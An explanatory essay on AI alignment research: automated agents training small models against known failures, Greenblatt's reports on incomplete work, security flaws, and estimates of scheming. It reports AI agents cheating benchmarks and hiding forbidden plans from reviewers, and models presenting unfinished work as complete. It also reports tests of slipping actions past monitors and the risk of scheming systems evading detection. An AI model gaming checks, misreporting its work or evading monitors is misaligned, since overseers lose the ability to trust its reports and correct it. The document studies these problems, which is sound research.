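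*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, obeying disguised harmful requests, reward hacking and hiding uncertainty. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods and sharing their results. Each method was used to train a small model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about half an hour on one chip.

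The agents tried to improve a model's results on three to five benchmarks at once. The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed, and the overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. Neglecting one benchmark therefore lowered the overall score sharply. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap would get 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also barred the agents from copying a stronger model's answers.

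For each of the ten failures, the top method improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke it. In a separate test, agents that optimised only one benchmark found no method that generalised.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the distance and the humans closed 20%. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.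 The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the people earned $150 an hour.

The contest wasn't equal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck alone would raise it. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high. The tests on unseen benchmarks are better evidence that the methods work.

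In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet had been optimising for that audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

This is progress on alignment, and it is evidence that checkable rewards can help alignment research as well as capability research. But it is what Carlsmith calls "number go up" research. People had already noticed each failure, defined it and built benchmarks for it. Nobody can give an agent a score to improve for a failure nobody has thought of, or one that appears only in systems more capable than today's. A model that deceives people only when it could gain something lasting might pass every existing test of honesty.

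Chen and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They add that some failures may appear only after days of independent work, so an agent could test only a few remedies instead of the hundreds it tests now. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

A monitoring model flagged cheating in 39 of the study's 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it used training data that imitated the benchmark or hid from the reviewer that its plan was forbidden. None of these became a reported method, but the count includes only cheating that the monitor recognised, and the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

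### Finished, or only looking finished?

Greenblatt's experience with less measurable work was much worse. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, he reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often left parts of difficult tasks undone and then described the work as complete. His impression was that the apparent quality of AI work was improving faster than its actual quality, especially where the work was hard to check.

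He once asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several jobs at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed, and in its summary the model presented the old versions as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When he asked whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't.

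Another time, an AI built a set of test questions that revealed part of their answers. It showed him a neat sample without comment. When he asked whether it noticed any issues, it identified the flaw immediately.

A second AI reviewer caught many of these problems, but the first AI's confident write-ups sometimes misled the reviewer. Companies' own tests also find such behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues cite results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time.

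Greenblatt's main explanation is that training rewarded models for work that looked finished. Suppose models fail at a difficult part of a task 60% of the time, and a grader always notices a failed attempt but notices a missing part only 20% of the time. A model that skips the difficult part then loses reward a third as often as one that attempts it. Models could learn to skip difficult parts this way without planning to deceive anyone, and Greenblatt doesn't think they are deliberately sabotaging his work.

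Some of the behaviour may have other causes:

- The model may lack the skill. Greenblatt thinks poor testing of whole programs comes partly from bad engineering taste, and that models sometimes relax a requirement because they don't understand it.
- It may be running out of room. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before filling its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. Opus 4.6 has a window five times as large and left far fewer tasks badly incomplete.
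- It may be overcautious. Training that punishes models for tampering with tests could make them reluctant to change tests that need changing.
- It may be following the tone of earlier text. An AI that takes over a project with an optimistic report tends to continue in the same spirit.

The quick admissions suggest that lack of skill isn't the whole explanation, since the models could recognise the faults once he asked. The admissions don't prove that the models had noticed the faults earlier, because a problem is easier to find when someone asks about it. The agents in LabBench likewise had knowledge that they used only after a hint.

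Whether slow progress on judgement gives people more time depends on its cause. If models can't judge plans, they would also plan a takeover badly. But if they do careless work because training rewarded work that looked good, they may have better judgement than their work shows, and might use it to pursue other goals. Oversight is weaker in both cases. Greenblatt argues that the danger from a model depends mostly on its underlying ability, while its usefulness for safety research also depends on whether it tries to do the work well.

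These observations come from one researcher and cover two models that newer ones have since replaced. His tasks were unusually hard, and he often left agents to do them alone. He thought the problem had so far harmed safety work only modestly more than capability work. He gave a 70% chance that it would shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, but thought it very likely to persist where even experts disagree about what good work looks like. Companies have a strong incentive to fix failures that customers notice, but less incentive to fix failures in research on controlling a superintelligence, which few customers request.

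### Finding flaws and deciding whom to trust

Some of the work of defending against AI doesn't depend on judgement. If an AI reports a security flaw in a program, an engineer can confirm it by running an attack that exploits it, then run the attack again after the repair, along with the program's usual tests. In his earlier post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt described models as "quite good" at hacking, partly because they know so much about the subject. Attackers and defenders can both use this skill.

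However, the defender has to be more thorough than the attacker. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each one that remains. If the defender has a 90% chance of repairing each flaw beforehand, the attacker still has a 64% chance of finding at least one. If the defender's chance rises to 99%, the attacker's falls to about 10%. Defenders can start before the program's release and search it as often as they can afford, so cheap AI that can search continuously could help them more than it helps attackers. But a repair protects only those who install it, and a hospital may not be able to shut down its equipment on the day the repair is released.

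Some methods of overseeing AI can also be checked. Researchers can instruct a model to slip a forbidden action past a monitor and count how often it succeeds. Chen and colleagues suggest having automated researchers use this kind of test to find better monitoring methods. The score would measure how well a monitor handles the tricks the attacking model tried, though a more capable system might use others.

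A decision about whether to trust or deploy a new system is much harder to check. Bowkis and colleagues want an estimate of the probability that the system is scheming, by which they mean covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The decisive test would be to let the system act where it could do serious harm, but the estimate is meant to make that test unnecessary.

The estimate can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose people start at even odds that a model is scheming, and ten studies each double the odds that it isn't. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and therefore show nothing, the probability is about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. AI-written studies may share more assumptions than human ones, because the same model could write all ten.

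Science usually corrects such mistakes eventually. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise, and the delay did little harm. But an over-optimistic safety estimate could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error. A decision to pause is also hard to judge afterwards, because if a company holds back a model and nothing goes wrong, nobody learns what the model would have done.

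### What to watch for

Models' failures at planning would be more reassuring if they persisted when the models had every incentive to succeed. Researchers could train models on long strategy games against competent opponents, where the result is clear and models get no reward for only seeming to play well. If the models still planned badly in new situations, they would probably lack the skill, and people could expect more time before models were able to plan a takeover. If they planned well in those situations but kept giving users careless advice, the advice would be little evidence of whether they could plan a takeover.

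The most direct measure for oversight would compare how much the same agents speed up capability projects and safety projects within one company, counting the time people spend finding and correcting mistakes. If the gap widened in favor of capability projects, that would support the view that oversight is falling behind. It would also support this view if models stopped overstating their work in software but continued to do so in conceptual research, as Greenblatt expects.

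Success in Carlsmith's proposed experiments would be evidence for the opposite conclusion, particularly if AI helped readers find planted errors in philosophy as well as in physics. It would also be evidence for that conclusion if automated researchers discovered serious failures nobody had listed and built tests for them that still worked on later models.

A few years without a serious incident could mean that AI can't plan a takeover, or, as Greenblatt warns, that scheming systems are waiting and haven't been caught.
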